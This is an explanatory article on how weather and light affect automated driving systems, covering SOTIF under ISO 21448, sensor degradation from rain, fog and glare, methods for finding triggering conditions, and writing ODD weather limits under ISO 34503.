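# Weather and lighting in the operational design domain and SOTIF validation of automated driving

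## How weather and light make a fault-free driving system unsafe

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task while active: steering, braking, accelerating, monitoring the road and responding to what is on it. Safety engineers have long worked on the danger of a vehicle's electronics failing, but fog, heavy rain, snow, glare or darkness can lead an ADS into a crash even when nothing in it has failed.

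Suppose a car under automated control is travelling at 100 km/h on a winter morning, and the road bends towards the rising sun. A van has broken down in the lane ahead. Sunlight floods the part of the camera image where the van is, so the software, which looks for the outlines of vehicles, does not detect it. The camera has passed its self-test, the computer is running the code its developers wrote, and the brakes are in order. As the car gets closer, the van grows in the image until its outline is clear of the glare. The software then recognises the van and the car brakes hard, but too late to avoid hitting it.

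*Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision* (Smith, Dudley and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same problem with heavy rain that cuts a camera's range from 100 metres to 20. Unless the vehicle allows for the loss, it will wrongly infer that the road beyond 20 metres is clear. At 100 km/h a car covers 20 metres in 0.7 seconds, and hard braking on a dry road (8 m/s²) takes about 48 metres even with no reaction time. At 50 km/h the same braking takes 12 metres, so the car might just have stopped in time. The danger therefore comes from the car keeping its speed as well as from the lost range. It does not slow down because its list of obstacles is empty both when the road is clear and when the sensor is blinded. Similar crashes have happened on real roads, including the nine low-visibility crashes of Tesla cars, one of them fatal, in *FSD Collisions in Reduced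 Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a summary by the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA.

### Who has to respond

Whether anyone else should have caught the mistake depends on the level of automation. The usual scale comes from the standards body ISO and the engineers' association SAE International. Their *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), which SAE also publishes as J3016, distinguishes six levels. The term ADS covers only Levels 3 to 5.

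| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road and reacts | Who responds when the system cannot go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system share | Driver | Driver |
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | A user who is ready to take over |
| 4, high automation | System | System | System |
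| 5, full automation | System | System | System |

At Level 2, the person behind the wheel should have been watching the road and should have braked for the van. The scale assigns roles according to the system's design, not the driver's conduct, so a driver who neglects the task is still the driver. ISO and SAE do not count a brief lapse in a Level 1 or 2 feature as a system failure if it results from the feature's inherent design limits, because the driver is there to compensate.

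At Level 3 the user may look away but has to take over when the system issues a request. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives the example of a snowstorm that prompts the system to alert the driver. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request, which works better for a snowstorm than for sudden glare. At 100 km/h a car covers 139 metres in five seconds, so if the request goes out only when the camera is already dazzled, the car could reach a stationary van 100 metres ahead before the driver takes over.

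At Level 4 nobody on board has to respond, and there may be nobody on board. The system must deal with the situation on its own, but only within stated conditions, a limit that Level 5 does not have.

Those stated conditions, which include weather and light, are the operational design domain (ODD) in which a developer has designed a driving system to work. The entry for *operational design domain* in the vocabulary standard ISO/TS 14812 gives the example of a feature for slow traffic on motorway-type roads "under fair weather conditions". An ODD exit occurs when actual conditions pass one of the limits while the system is active. If the developer of the car in the scene had excluded low sun straight ahead, the car left the ODD at the bend in the road. If not, the glare was within the ODD and the system was supposed to cope with it.

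Fallback is the response when normal automated driving cannot continue. Either a person takes over driving, or the person or the system brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. ISO and SAE define that condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The vehicle may stop in its lane or leave the traffic first. Under their definition, only a system failure or an ODD exit calls for fallback. On a strict reading, sun glare that dazzles a working camera inside the ODD is neither. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) uses a wider definition that also covers the detection of a functional insufficiency, which is a gap in what the developer specified or in what the system can do.

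### A dead camera and a dazzled one

The ISO 26262 series covers functional safety, which is the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which ISO defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies.

If the image sensor in the van's camera fails just before the bend, the picture goes black or freezes. This is a malfunction, so it falls under ISO 26262, and developers can guard against it with a spare camera and diagnostics that detect the missing picture. If the sun dazzles the camera instead, every frame still arrives on time, but the pixels facing the sun stay at their maximum value because the sensor cannot register any more light. Nothing deviates from the design, so this case falls under ISO 21448. A spare camera of the same type helps little, because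 the sun dazzles both. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) likewise matches hardware, calibration and software faults with ISO 26262, and environmental interference with ISO 21448.

ISO 21448 breaks the dazzled-camera case into a chain of causes. The low sun is the triggering condition, a specific condition of the scenario that sets off the harmful reaction. It activates a performance insufficiency, the camera's limited range of brightness. The perception software then fails to detect the van, and the car fails to brake, which is the hazardous behaviour. There may also be an insufficiency of specification, for instance if nobody wrote a requirement that the car slow down in glare. The standard also sets out a procedure for finding triggering conditions before they cause a crash.

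The two standards overlap somewhat. ISO lists weather as a cause of hazards within the scope of both. For example, water in a connector can cause an ordinary fault. ISO also concedes that one could classify functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, which come from design rather than wear. It separates the two because ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and covers only deviations from it, which excludes the low-sun crash because that can happen without any deviation.

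### What weather and light do to each sensor

Most automated vehicles combine cameras with LiDAR, which times the return of laser pulses, and radar, which does something similar with radio waves at around 77 GHz. The three have different weaknesses, though the differences are less clear-cut than summaries of the field suggest. Much of the best evidence comes from Smith and colleagues at Britain's National Physical Laboratory and Met Office, who pointed all three sensors at fixed targets outdoors for two years while measuring the weather.

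**Cameras** depend on light from the scene, so almost all adverse weather and lighting degrades their images. Darkness leaves too little light, and fog, rain and snow reduce contrast. On the British site, the camera's sharpness improved with visibility, measured as meteorological optical range (MOR), up to about 1,000 metres and levelled off beyond that. Water on the glass mattered as much as water in the air. In rain of less than 7 mm/h, droplets on the camera's window sometimes blurred the picture more than much heavier rain had earlier the same day. Spray from other vehicles has both effects. The detectors in *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles* (2021) placed small false objects around rear lights and sometimes missed vehicles completely, most notably at night. Glare tends to be worst when the sun is at an oblique angle near the edge of the camera's view or just outside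 it, according to *Methodology for Test Case Allocation based on a Formalized ODD* (2025). Wet roads can also cause glare. *SemanticSpray++* (2024), a dataset recorded behind a lead vehicle on a wet airstrip, includes images in which reflected sunlight hides that vehicle. In *Analysis of SWIR Imaging Detection Performance Under Adverse Environmental Conditions*, Mehra, Riffard and colleagues (2026) collected 532 image pairs in which a short-wave infrared camera clearly outperformed an ordinary one. The pairs fell into four groups: windscreen glare, droplets on the windscreen, low-contrast objects and distant vehicles.

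**LiDAR** supplies its own light, so it works in darkness, but strong sunlight adds background light that the detector must separate from its own pulses. Water in the air is the main problem. It weakens the pulse in both directions and reflects part of it straight into the detector, so the sensor misses real objects and reports false ones. *Multimodal Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles*, a review, reports that rain of 45 mm/h cut recognition distance by about 30%. For fog, it reports a loss of roughly 25%, but also a case with no returns from beyond 20 metres when visibility was 50 metres. Differences in fog density presumably explain the gap. Snowflakes create false positives, and the spray benchmark's detectors reported ghost objects inside the spray cloud while missing the vehicle that produced it. Water, ice or dirt on the sensor's cover also blocks the beam. These effects are hard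 to predict from the weather alone. Smith and colleagues found that the strength of LiDAR returns closely followed visibility in fog when visibility was below about 750 metres, but had no strong link with rain rate in a light shower. The number of points on a target increased in rain, probably because its wet surface scattered more light.

**Radar** is unaffected by darkness and glare and performs best of the three sensors in bad weather, but weather can still degrade it. In a downpour of more than 100 mm/h, with some hail, the signal from a target 175 metres away fell by 20 dB, a hundredfold loss of power that almost hid the target. Across that day's rain, the signal fell by about 0.16 dB for each extra millimetre per hour, so a moderate shower of 10 mm/h weakens it by less than 2 dB. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* notes that heavy rain also produces false echoes at short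 range. The signal also fell steadily through the morning in the one fog event that Smith and colleagues present for radar, although reviews commonly describe radar as unaffected by fog. Smith and colleagues attribute the fall to droplets gathering on the targets and the sensor, and the signal from one of the three targets had not recovered when the fog cleared. Water, dust or other dirt on a radar's cover weakens the signal in any weather.

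These measurements show that fog and spray degrade cameras and LiDAR together, so a vehicle with both has less redundancy than its number of sensors suggests. All three sensor types also took time to recover after the heavy rain stopped, so a driving system cannot assume that its sensors are clear as soon as the rain ends.

### Grip and standing water

Weather also affects tyre grip. On ice or snow, even a car with perfect perception needs a longer distance to stop. If the available braking falls from 8 to 3 m/s², the braking distance from 100 km/h grows from 48 metres to about 129. A car is safe only if it can stop within the distance over which it reliably detects obstacles. Snow can both shorten the detection distance and lengthen the stopping distance, but a test of the sensors alone will measure only the first effect.

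Loss of grip can still be a SOTIF matter. ISO names limited actuation as an example of a performance insufficiency, so the standard covers a system that plans its braking for a dry road while driving on a wet one. The standard does not cover stability control, which has its own well-established methods.

Standing water can affect both grip and perception. It can lift the tyres off the road, and Possenti and colleagues note that water on asphalt removes the LiDAR returns normally received from the ground. A puddle can therefore leave a gap in the vehicle's data about the road, even on a clear day hours after the rain.

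### Four practical problems

A developer has to find the triggers before putting such a vehicle on the road, and a list of weather types is not enough to identify them. The crash in the scene required the sun at that height, a road that turned towards it and a van in the wrong part of the image. ISO allows for triggers that build up gradually from several conditions.

The developer then has to set limits that the vehicle can measure, which rules out terms like "fair weather". A single number may not work for all the sensors, because visibility in metres describes conditions fairly well for a camera but badly for a radar.

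Once the car is on the road, conditions outside the limits of its operational design domain must be detected early enough for a driver or the system to respond. A weather report covers too wide an area to give the rain rate at the car, and even an accurate rain rate can't show whether there is a droplet in front of the lens.

The developer must still prove that the whole arrangement is safe enough, first to its own engineers and then to a regulator. Dangerous weather is rare and cannot be scheduled. The British test site ran around the clock for just over two years and recorded 206 hours of mist or fog with visibility below 1,000 metres, about one hour in a hundred. The fog, the light and the sensors were all suitable for measurement in only a few of those events.

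## Identifying the weather and lighting conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour

Under ISO 21448, a condition is a trigger only if it starts a chain of events that can end in injury. Heavy rain does not qualify by itself, because a vehicle may drive through it without trouble. Developers need this definition to find dangerous weather before customers encounter it.

### From weather to injury

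Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) traced that chain through the standard's definitions in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, using the example of an automated car behind a truck carrying plates of ice.

| Link | ISO's definition | The truck with ice |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering condition | A "specific condition of a scenario that serves as an initiator" of a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour | Ice plates lie on the truck |
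| Functional insufficiency | An insufficiency of specification, or a performance insufficiency ("limitation of the technical capability") | The car's sensors get only a restricted view of the load |
| Hazardous behaviour | None | The car does not increase its distance |
| Hazard | "potential source of harm caused by the hazardous behaviour at the vehicle level" | The gap to the truck is too short |
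| Hazardous event | Only diagrams, in which a hazard meets conditions that can turn it into harm | The ice starts to fall |
| Harm | "physical injury or damage to the health of persons" (from ISO 26262) | The ice hits the car and injures people inside |

Here the car drives as usual when it should drop back, and that omission counts as hazardous behaviour. The falling ice can instead be the trigger if the developer specified a poor evasive manoeuvre. The hazardous behaviour is then a swerve into the next lane.

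Neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 defines hazardous behaviour, although the definitions of trigger, insufficiency and hazard rely on it. Putze and colleagues propose defining a hazard as a potential source of harm, and hazardous behaviour as behaviour that can lead to a hazard. For now, developers have to settle borderline cases themselves, such as whether a car that slows to 50 km/h on a motorway in drizzle is behaving hazardously.

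According to a note in ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), the draft that preceded the standard, an insufficiency is only "potential" until someone establishes that it can lead to hazardous behaviour. The same caution applies to weather, so fog on a list of conditions is only a potential trigger until analysis or a test links it to hazardous behaviour by the car.

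Work on a second edition of the standard began on 14 October 2025, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN. ISO's entry for *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* shows the project at the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026, so the 2022 edition still applies.

### The four scenario areas

ISO sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. The weather examples in this table are illustrations.

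| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: midday drizzle, which the car handled in tests | Area 2: low sun, which hid a stopped van in tests |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: hail at dusk, which nobody considered but the car can handle | Area 3: sunlight reflected from a wet road, which nobody considered and which hides a lane marking |

*Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020), a study for NHTSA, describes how scenarios move between the areas. A scenario moves from Area 3 to Area 2 when developers discover it, and then to Area 1 when they show that a countermeasure works. Developers do not search Area 4. New hazards can also appear during development, because the chosen camera or radar may have limits that the earlier analysis did not cover.

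The two hazardous areas need different evidence. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), developers must evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly and show by statistical testing that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. They must also allow for dependence between scenarios and triggers. Rain, for instance, tends to cause queues, so a car is more likely to meet stationary traffic when its camera performs worst. A developer who multiplied the average frequency of rain by the average frequency of queues would understate the risk.

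### What the standard requires when the trigger is weather or light

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) describes an iterative process. In Clause 5, the developer specifies the function and its architecture, and considers performance insufficiencies and countermeasures. For weather and lighting, this would include each sensor's range in fog or darkness and what the car should do when that range shrinks.

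Clause 6 covers vehicle-level hazards, such as braking too late or unnecessarily, and acceptance criteria, which state how much residual risk is tolerable. Under ISO 26262, engineers grade a hazard by its severity, its controllability and how often the relevant situation arises. Clause 6 leaves out frequency and considers only whether severity and controllability are zero. Putze and colleagues regard this as a possible step backwards, for which the standard gives no general reason. Leaving out frequency does help with weather, since a developer cannot dismiss a hazard at this stage on the grounds that freezing fog is rare.

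Clause 7 requires the developer to systematically analyse potential functional insufficiencies and their triggering conditions in sensors, planning algorithms and actuators, as well as foreseeable misuse. The developer then judges the system's response to each trigger. The response is acceptable if the residual risk is below the acceptance criteria and no known scenario exposes particular road users to unreasonable risk. The second condition is important in darkness, because a car that regularly fails to detect pedestrians in dark clothing is unacceptable even if its average risk across all road users is low.

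If the response is not acceptable, Clause 8 offers four kinds of remedy: modifying the system, restricting the function, handing over authority, and addressing misuse. The developer then updates the specification from Clause 5 and repeats the analysis. Clause 13, which ISO added in 2022, extends the work to vehicles in service. Some triggers are discovered only at that stage, such as the flooded roads that led to a recall by the robotaxi company Waymo.

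The SOTIF standard contains few binding requirements. Putze and colleagues found "shall" statements only in the short subsections on objectives, and no requirement in Clauses 6, 7 or 9 to quantify risk. *Risk Management Core* (2023) adds that the standard gives general guidelines for identifying performance insufficiencies but refers to no method for identifying insufficiencies of specification. In practice, developers choose their own methods of searching for triggering conditions.

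### A worked example: low sun after rain

*STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes a triggering condition as a combination of scenario conditions. The combination matters, for example, when the sun is low and the road is wet.

Suppose a Level 3 car is using a camera to follow its lane at 100 km/h. The rain has just stopped and the sun has come out, 5° above the horizon and slightly to the left of the road ahead. At that angle, a flat film of water reflects more than half of the light that reaches it, compared with about 2% of light from overhead. The reflection forms a bright band along the left-hand lane marking. For a camera 1.4 metres above the ground, the centre of the band is about 16 metres ahead.

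The next table uses invented brightness values for a camera that can register up to 100 units.

| Scene | Asphalt | White line | Camera records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road, low sun | 10 | 40 | 10 and 40, so the line is clear |
| Wet road, cloud | 4 | 16 | 4 and 16, so the line is clear |
| Wet road, low sun | 204 | 216 | 100 and 100, so the line disappears |

The sun and the water hide the line only in combination, because sunlight reflected off the water adds about 200 units of brightness to both the paint and the asphalt. Even a camera with unlimited dynamic range would record the line as only 6% brighter than the road, rather than four times as bright.

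The performance insufficiency is the camera's limited range and its dependence on contrast. The software mistakes the edge of the bright band for the lane marking, and the car steers towards it. A heading error of 2° moves the car sideways at almost a metre per second, so a typical car in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane crosses the line in under a second. The hazard is leaving the lane, which becomes a hazardous event if another vehicle is alongside. Becker and colleagues list two relevant triggers in general form: light reflections that affect the detection of lane markings, and features such as skid marks that the software mistakes for them.

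The developer can respond in three ways, which are not exclusive:

- **A requirement.** If the specification did not cover the loss of one marking, the developer adds a rule. For example, the car must hold its last reliable course, slow down and request a takeover when the detected lane disagrees with the map.
- **A design change.** The car needs another source for its position in the lane. LiDAR is a doubtful choice, because water on asphalt also removes its returns from the ground. The car could follow the vehicle in front, but Becker and colleagues list a swerving lead vehicle as a trigger in its own right. A detailed map with precise positioning avoids both problems, provided that the positioning does not itself rely on lane markings.
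- **An ODD limit.** The developer excludes driving towards a low sun on a wet road, with a number for each condition. The car can calculate the sun's position from the time, its location and its heading, but it has to measure how wet the road is.

The developer has to repeat the Clause 7 analysis after any of these changes, because a takeover request or a new positioning system introduces its own weaknesses.

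### Ways of finding triggers

The low-sun case is also a useful test of search methods, since a method that tries one condition at a time will miss it.

Checklists based on sensor physics are the simplest approach. Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, applied one to the emergency braking of a robot vehicle with four LiDAR sensors. They started from clear weather and dry asphalt, then added conditions from a database that grades rain, snow and fog as light, medium or heavy, and checked whether each would affect sensing, perception software, decisions or actuation. Heavy snow could shorten the sensors' range so much that the robot detected an obstacle too late, so they suggested adding radar. Heavy fog could be mistaken for an obstacle and cause false braking. Heavy rain, which they defined as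 more than 7.6 mm/h, could lengthen the braking distance.

The effect of rain can be checked with their formula for the distance at which the robot must start to react. At 50 km/h, with a one-second response and braking of 5 m/s², the distance is 40 metres. If the wet road allowed only 3 m/s², it would be 57 metres. They proposed detecting rain and changing the braking value in the formula. The strength of a checklist is this kind of traceability. In its first pass, however, the method adds only one condition to each scenario, to make the cause easier to identify, so it would miss the combination of low sun and a wet road.

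An ontology, a formal description of things and the relations between them, can generate combinations of conditions. In *An Ontology-based Method to Identify Triggering Conditions for Perception Insufficiency*, Xing, Jia and colleagues (2022) built one ontology for sources of perception problems, such as rain, leaves or pedestrians, and another for the stages of perception. They combined the two and assumed the worst case for each property. As an example of several relations acting together, they describe a road surface that is both wet and sunlit, which causes a strong reflection.

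Xing and colleagues applied the method to a Level 3 road sweeper with one camera and two LiDAR sensors. It produced 87 triggering conditions, of which they tested 20 on a campus road. Fifteen caused unexpected behaviour, and eight of those were risky. Four of the 20 tests involved rain or light:

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Strong sunlight behind a pedestrian at nightfall | Camera missed the pedestrian; risky behaviour |
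| Street lamp behind a pedestrian at night | No unexpected behaviour reported |
| Water droplets on the camera | Sweeper hesitated to brake |
| Water droplets on the LiDAR | Near collision; safety driver intervened |

In the sunlight test, the LiDAR detected the pedestrian only as a static obstacle, so the sweeper tried to drive around a person who might have moved, when it should have stopped and waited. A test of the camera alone would have shown the missed detection but not this behaviour. The droplet results are also important because the sweeper's ODD included light rain. However, the researchers chose typical cases to test, so the success rate of 15 in 20 cannot be generalised to the other 67 conditions.

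In systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), analysts start from control actions, such as a steering command, instead of from sensors. They ask when it would be unsafe to give, omit or mistime each action, then look for causes. Using the 2019 predecessor of the standard, Becker and colleagues combined STPA with a review of known sensor limits for a generic Level 3 highway system that uses cameras, radar and maps. To prompt ideas, they compiled 210 scenario variables, many of them from the US database of fatal crashes. They identified four vehicle-level hazards, 59 potential triggers from system limitations, 22 from foreseeable misuse and 126 possible countermeasures.

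Several of those triggers involve weather or light, including reduced visibility, reflections and shadows, a film of water on the radar, black ice that the camera cannot detect, and a sudden change that brings the system to the edge of its ODD sooner than expected. The crash variables also led the team to include crosswinds. Their countermeasure for wind and black ice compares the planned path with the car's actual path, which works even when a camera cannot detect the hazard.

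The NHTSA study relied on analysis alone, without simulation or tests, and many of its triggers, such as "conditions that reduce visibility", are too general to test. Becker and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that the 2019 text gave no clear guidance on the level of detail. They suggest using the scenario variables to break general triggers down into specific ones.

A Bayesian network links variables by conditional probabilities, so it can represent effects that arise only when conditions combine. Suppose a camera loses the lane marking on wet roads 2% of the time without low sun and 60% of the time with low sun. If low sun accounts for 3% of driving on wet roads, the average loss on wet roads is still under 4%, which hides the dangerous case. A network represents the 60% separately, but the rarest combinations have the least data. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation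 to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, cite work by Adee and colleagues that used a Bayesian network to model the limitations of LiDAR and search for triggers.

Patel and Jung's study shows how hard it is to confirm a trigger from recorded driving data. They set a LiDAR object detector to reject uncertain detections so that, in clear weather, the share of false detections among those it kept stayed below a limit. They then applied the same setting to recordings made in rain, where the detector exceeded the limit if each frame counted as independent. But frames from one recording resemble each other, and counting whole recordings instead left too few to reach a verdict. A common summary score for how well the detector's uncertainty separates correct from false detections did not fall in rain, so a developer who checked only that score would have seen no sign of a problem.

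Crash records are another form of field data. They identify real triggers, but only after harm has occurred. Most involve human drivers, so they will show the danger of crosswinds but not of droplets on a LiDAR sensor.

Developers can generate test scenarios instead of waiting for bad weather. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) proposes crossing ODD conditions with 21 driving behaviours and noting which conditions stress each behaviour most. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, automate the search for edge cases with two language models on a laptop. One model writes a scenario, the other criticises it, and a simulator runs the revised version. If the simulated robot crashes often or misses its goals, the system generates similar scenarios. Otherwise, it tries something new. Hodge and colleagues report that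 the system found more edge cases and hazards than baseline methods.

They tested a robot avoiding obstacles in a circular room, not a car in bad weather. The scenario format could describe weather, but weather is much harder to simulate. A language model may well propose low sun on a wet road, but the search will find nothing unless the simulator reproduces the reflection and its effect on the camera.

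### Why no list can be shown to be complete

Even if each of the 210 variables in the NHTSA study had only two values, there would be 21,945 pairs and more than 1.5 million groups of three. Low sun on a wet road involves at least three conditions, including the car's heading. Becker and colleagues say the list of variables is also open-ended. The industry experts they interviewed agreed that developers are unlikely ever to find all the unknown hazardous scenarios.

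ISO requires developers to search systematically for triggering conditions, use testing to argue that the remaining risk is low enough to meet the acceptance criteria, and keep monitoring after release. It does not require a complete list of triggers. This approach is reasonable, but it depends on test vehicles encountering the same conditions as customers' cars. Suppose a trigger occurs for two minutes a year per car. A test fleet of 50 cars would encounter it for 100 minutes in a year, perhaps without another vehicle nearby. A fleet of 100,000 customer cars would encounter it for about nine hours every day.

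An incomplete list also distorts calculations of risk. Putze and colleagues propose an upper bound on the probability of a harm H, which adds up all known combinations of trigger T, hazardous behaviour B and hazardous event E:

P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) × P(B given T) × P(E given B and T) × P(H given E, B and T)

The bound holds only under the stated assumption that the harm never arises from a combination outside the list. An undiscovered trigger adds nothing to the sum, so a team that searches less thoroughly will calculate a lower risk.

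In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) accept that ISO 21448 provides for repeated searches for triggering conditions, but object that it presumes developers can write complete enough specifications before deployment. They also argue that the definition of safety must include enforcing the ODD, because without a driver there is nobody to decide that the weather is too bad. The vehicle should not set out in such weather, and it should respond safely if an unforeseen condition suddenly takes it outside its ODD.

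That would protect against many unlisted triggers, as long as they occur in weather outside the limits. It would not help with low sun after a shower if the developer had allowed both wet roads and low sun but never considered them together.

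## Setting weather and light limits for the operational design domain

Once developers find weather that their system cannot handle, they have to exclude it from the operational design domain (ODD). A usable limit specifies a quantity (such as rain rate), a value with its unit, and which side of that value is inside the ODD.

### From a list of conditions to a limit

ISO 34503 (*Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, 2023) is the international standard for writing these limits. It divides driving conditions into scenery (such as roads and junctions), environmental conditions (including weather, airborne particles and light) and dynamic elements (such as traffic).

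ISO also separates the ODD, which is a specification of the driving system, from the conditions in the outside world. The target operational domain is the conditions in which the system will have to work, and the current operational domain is the conditions around the vehicle right now. Suppose a company designs a robotaxi for rain but not for snow, then uses it in a city with snowy winters. Snow belongs to the target domain but not to the ODD, and under ISO 34503 the company needs measures to control the extra risk. The simplest would be to keep the taxis in the depot when it snows.

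A list of conditions becomes an ODD only once a developer sets limits for a particular system. For rain, the developer has to decide how much the system can take. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) criticises ISO 34503 and the earlier British specification, PAS 1883, for calling their lists of attributes ODD taxonomies, when the lists describe operational domains in general.

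ASAM, an industry association that standardises data formats for vehicle development, accepts that no list of attributes can be exhaustive. But it wants developers to decide on every attribute in the list they have chosen, and to give each a binary boundary, so that any value is either inside or outside the operational design domain.

### Units and classes for rain, snow, fog and light

*Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), the first edition of PAS 1883, gave the following units and classes.

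| Attribute | Unit or measure | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Rainfall | mm/h, with the period and area of averaging | Light: below 2.5; moderate: 2.5 to 7.6; heavy: 7.6 to 50; violent: 50 to 100; cloudburst: above 100 |
| Snowfall | Visibility as a person judges it, reduced by snow alone | Light: above 1 km; moderate: 0.5 to 1 km; heavy: below 0.5 km |
| Particulates | For mist and fog, meteorological optical range (MOR) in metres | By type only: marine particles, mist or fog, sand and dust, smoke and pollution, volcanic ash |
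| Ambient light | Lux | Day: above 2,000; low ambient light: 1 to 2,000; night: below 1 |
| Sun | Degrees above the horizon; in front, behind, left or right | None |
| Cloud | Oktas (eighths of the sky) | Clear: 0 to 1; partly cloudy: 1 to 7; overcast: 8 |

According to BSI (2025), the British standards body, this specification informed ISO 34503. At least some of its rain classes also appear in ISO's work. ISO's draft of the standard, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), defines light rain as below 2.5 mm/h. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) reproduces part of ISO's taxonomy with a rain class from 2.5 to 7.6 mm/h. ISO also gives air temperature a separate subclause, whereas Khastgir mentioned it only in a note. The table shows the British boundaries, so a developer who claims conformity with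 ISO 34503 should check each figure against ISO's text.

Some of the classes are wide. Heavy rain runs from about 8 to 50 mm/h. At the 0.16 dB per mm/h that Smith and colleagues measured for radar, the signal loss would rise from about 1 dB to 8 dB over that range. A developer who allows "heavy rain" therefore has to show that the system works at 50 mm/h, not just at 8. The rain classes are optional, so the developer can instead state a rain rate between the class limits.

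The snow classes are hard for a vehicle to apply because they depend on what a person can see. Khastgir notes that snowfall rates are difficult to measure and that the build-up of snow on surfaces may matter more. Snow on the road counts as scenery rather than weather, as do ice, standing water and wet surfaces. An ODD that excludes falling snow but does not mention the road surface would therefore let a car drive on packed snow after the snowfall stops.

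The threshold for night is so low that a street lit to 10 lux would count as low ambient light rather than night. A developer might still describe tests as night driving, whether they took place only on dark rural roads or only under street lamps. The entry for the sun is more useful because it lets developers set a limit on low sun straight ahead.

### Inclusive, exclusive and conditional statements

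ISO 34503 covers three kinds of statement: inclusion, exclusion and conditional. Khastgir's examples use the phrases "we allow" and "we do not allow". Applied to the Level 3 motorway car that lost its lane marking in low sun on a wet road, they might read as follows, with illustrative values:

- **Inclusive:** We allow rainfall up to 7.6 mm/h, averaged over one minute.
- **Exclusive:** We do not allow snow or ice on the road.
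- **Conditional:** On a wet road, we do not allow driving towards a sun less than 10° above the horizon.

Without the conditional statement, the developer would have to exclude all wet roads or all low sun, or accept the dangerous combination. Khastgir points out that a checklist is easy to complete but may not capture such dependencies. Conditional statements can also restrict what the vehicle does. In Khastgir's example, a vehicle may drive at up to 70 mph in dry weather but only 40 mph in rain. ISO's draft uses the same numbers in km/h, so they are clearly illustrative rather than calculated.

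Under ISO's draft, a developer who names a general attribute in the ODD accepts everything below it in the hierarchy. An ODD that allows "rainfall" therefore includes cloudbursts of more than 100 mm/h. If a system can handle only light rain, its ODD needs to specify light rain.

Conditions that the ODD does not mention are another source of error. Restrictive mode excludes any condition the developer has not listed, while permissive mode includes it. According to *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), ASAM's OpenODD format lets developers choose one mode for the whole ODD or set it for each attribute. Restrictive mode is safer for weather. Hail and freezing rain are optional in Khastgir's taxonomy, so a developer who forgot to list them in a permissive ODD would allow both.

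Whether an ODD allows a condition can depend on the mode in which it is read. Khastgir includes the ODD for an off-road trial by the Capri project at Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London, both as a checklist and as text. The checklist excludes icy and flooded surfaces and allows snow and standing water in "small depths only". The text allows snow and standing water without mentioning depth, and it does not mention ice or flooding. The text therefore excludes ice in restrictive mode but allows it in permissive mode, and in both modes it allows snow and standing water of any depth.

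Software can catch some of these mistakes. Skoglund and colleagues wrote ISO 34503 as a template in Pkl, a configuration language from Apple. The template limits lane width to between 2.7 and 3.2 metres, for example, and a developer could limit the rain rate in the same way. Its default values save work but could hide a forgotten weather limit. Skoglund and colleagues recommend setting safety-critical parameters explicitly.

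Existing taxonomies rely on natural language and lack a standard way to exchange ODDs between tools. ASAM (2025) addressed this in April 2025 with OpenODD 1.0.0, which can represent an ODD as a spreadsheet or in several machine-readable formats and translate between them. Developers can also describe test scenarios in one of these formats, which should make it easier to check by computer whether a scenario with 5 mm/h of rain lies inside the ODD. The check cannot show whether the ODD's rain limit is sensible.

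### Rain and wind over space and time

A rain rate means little without its averaging period. If 10 mm of rain falls in ten minutes and the rest of the hour is dry, the hourly average is 10 mm/h, but the rate during the shower is 60 mm/h, which is violent rain. A car with a limit of 10 mm/h would be inside its ODD by the hourly average but far outside it by the ten-minute rate.

Khastgir requires a rain limit to state the time and area over which the rate is averaged. The rate could be, for example, a one-minute average at a rain gauge or an average across one pixel of a weather-radar image. Rain can vary within seconds and over tens of metres, so the rate at the car may be much higher than either average. Showers from convective clouds tend to be local and intense, whereas large weather systems bring more uniform rain. The Capri declaration appears in the same document as the requirement,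 but it gives no averaging period for its limits of 10 mm/h for rain and 15 m/s for wind.

For wind, Khastgir requires an average, preferably over two to ten minutes, and a gust value, which is the highest three-second average. Both matter for a high-sided lorry, because a gust can push it out of its lane even when the average is moderate. The Beaufort scale needs care because its speeds refer to measurements 10 metres above open, flat ground, and wind at car height or on an exposed bridge can be quite different.

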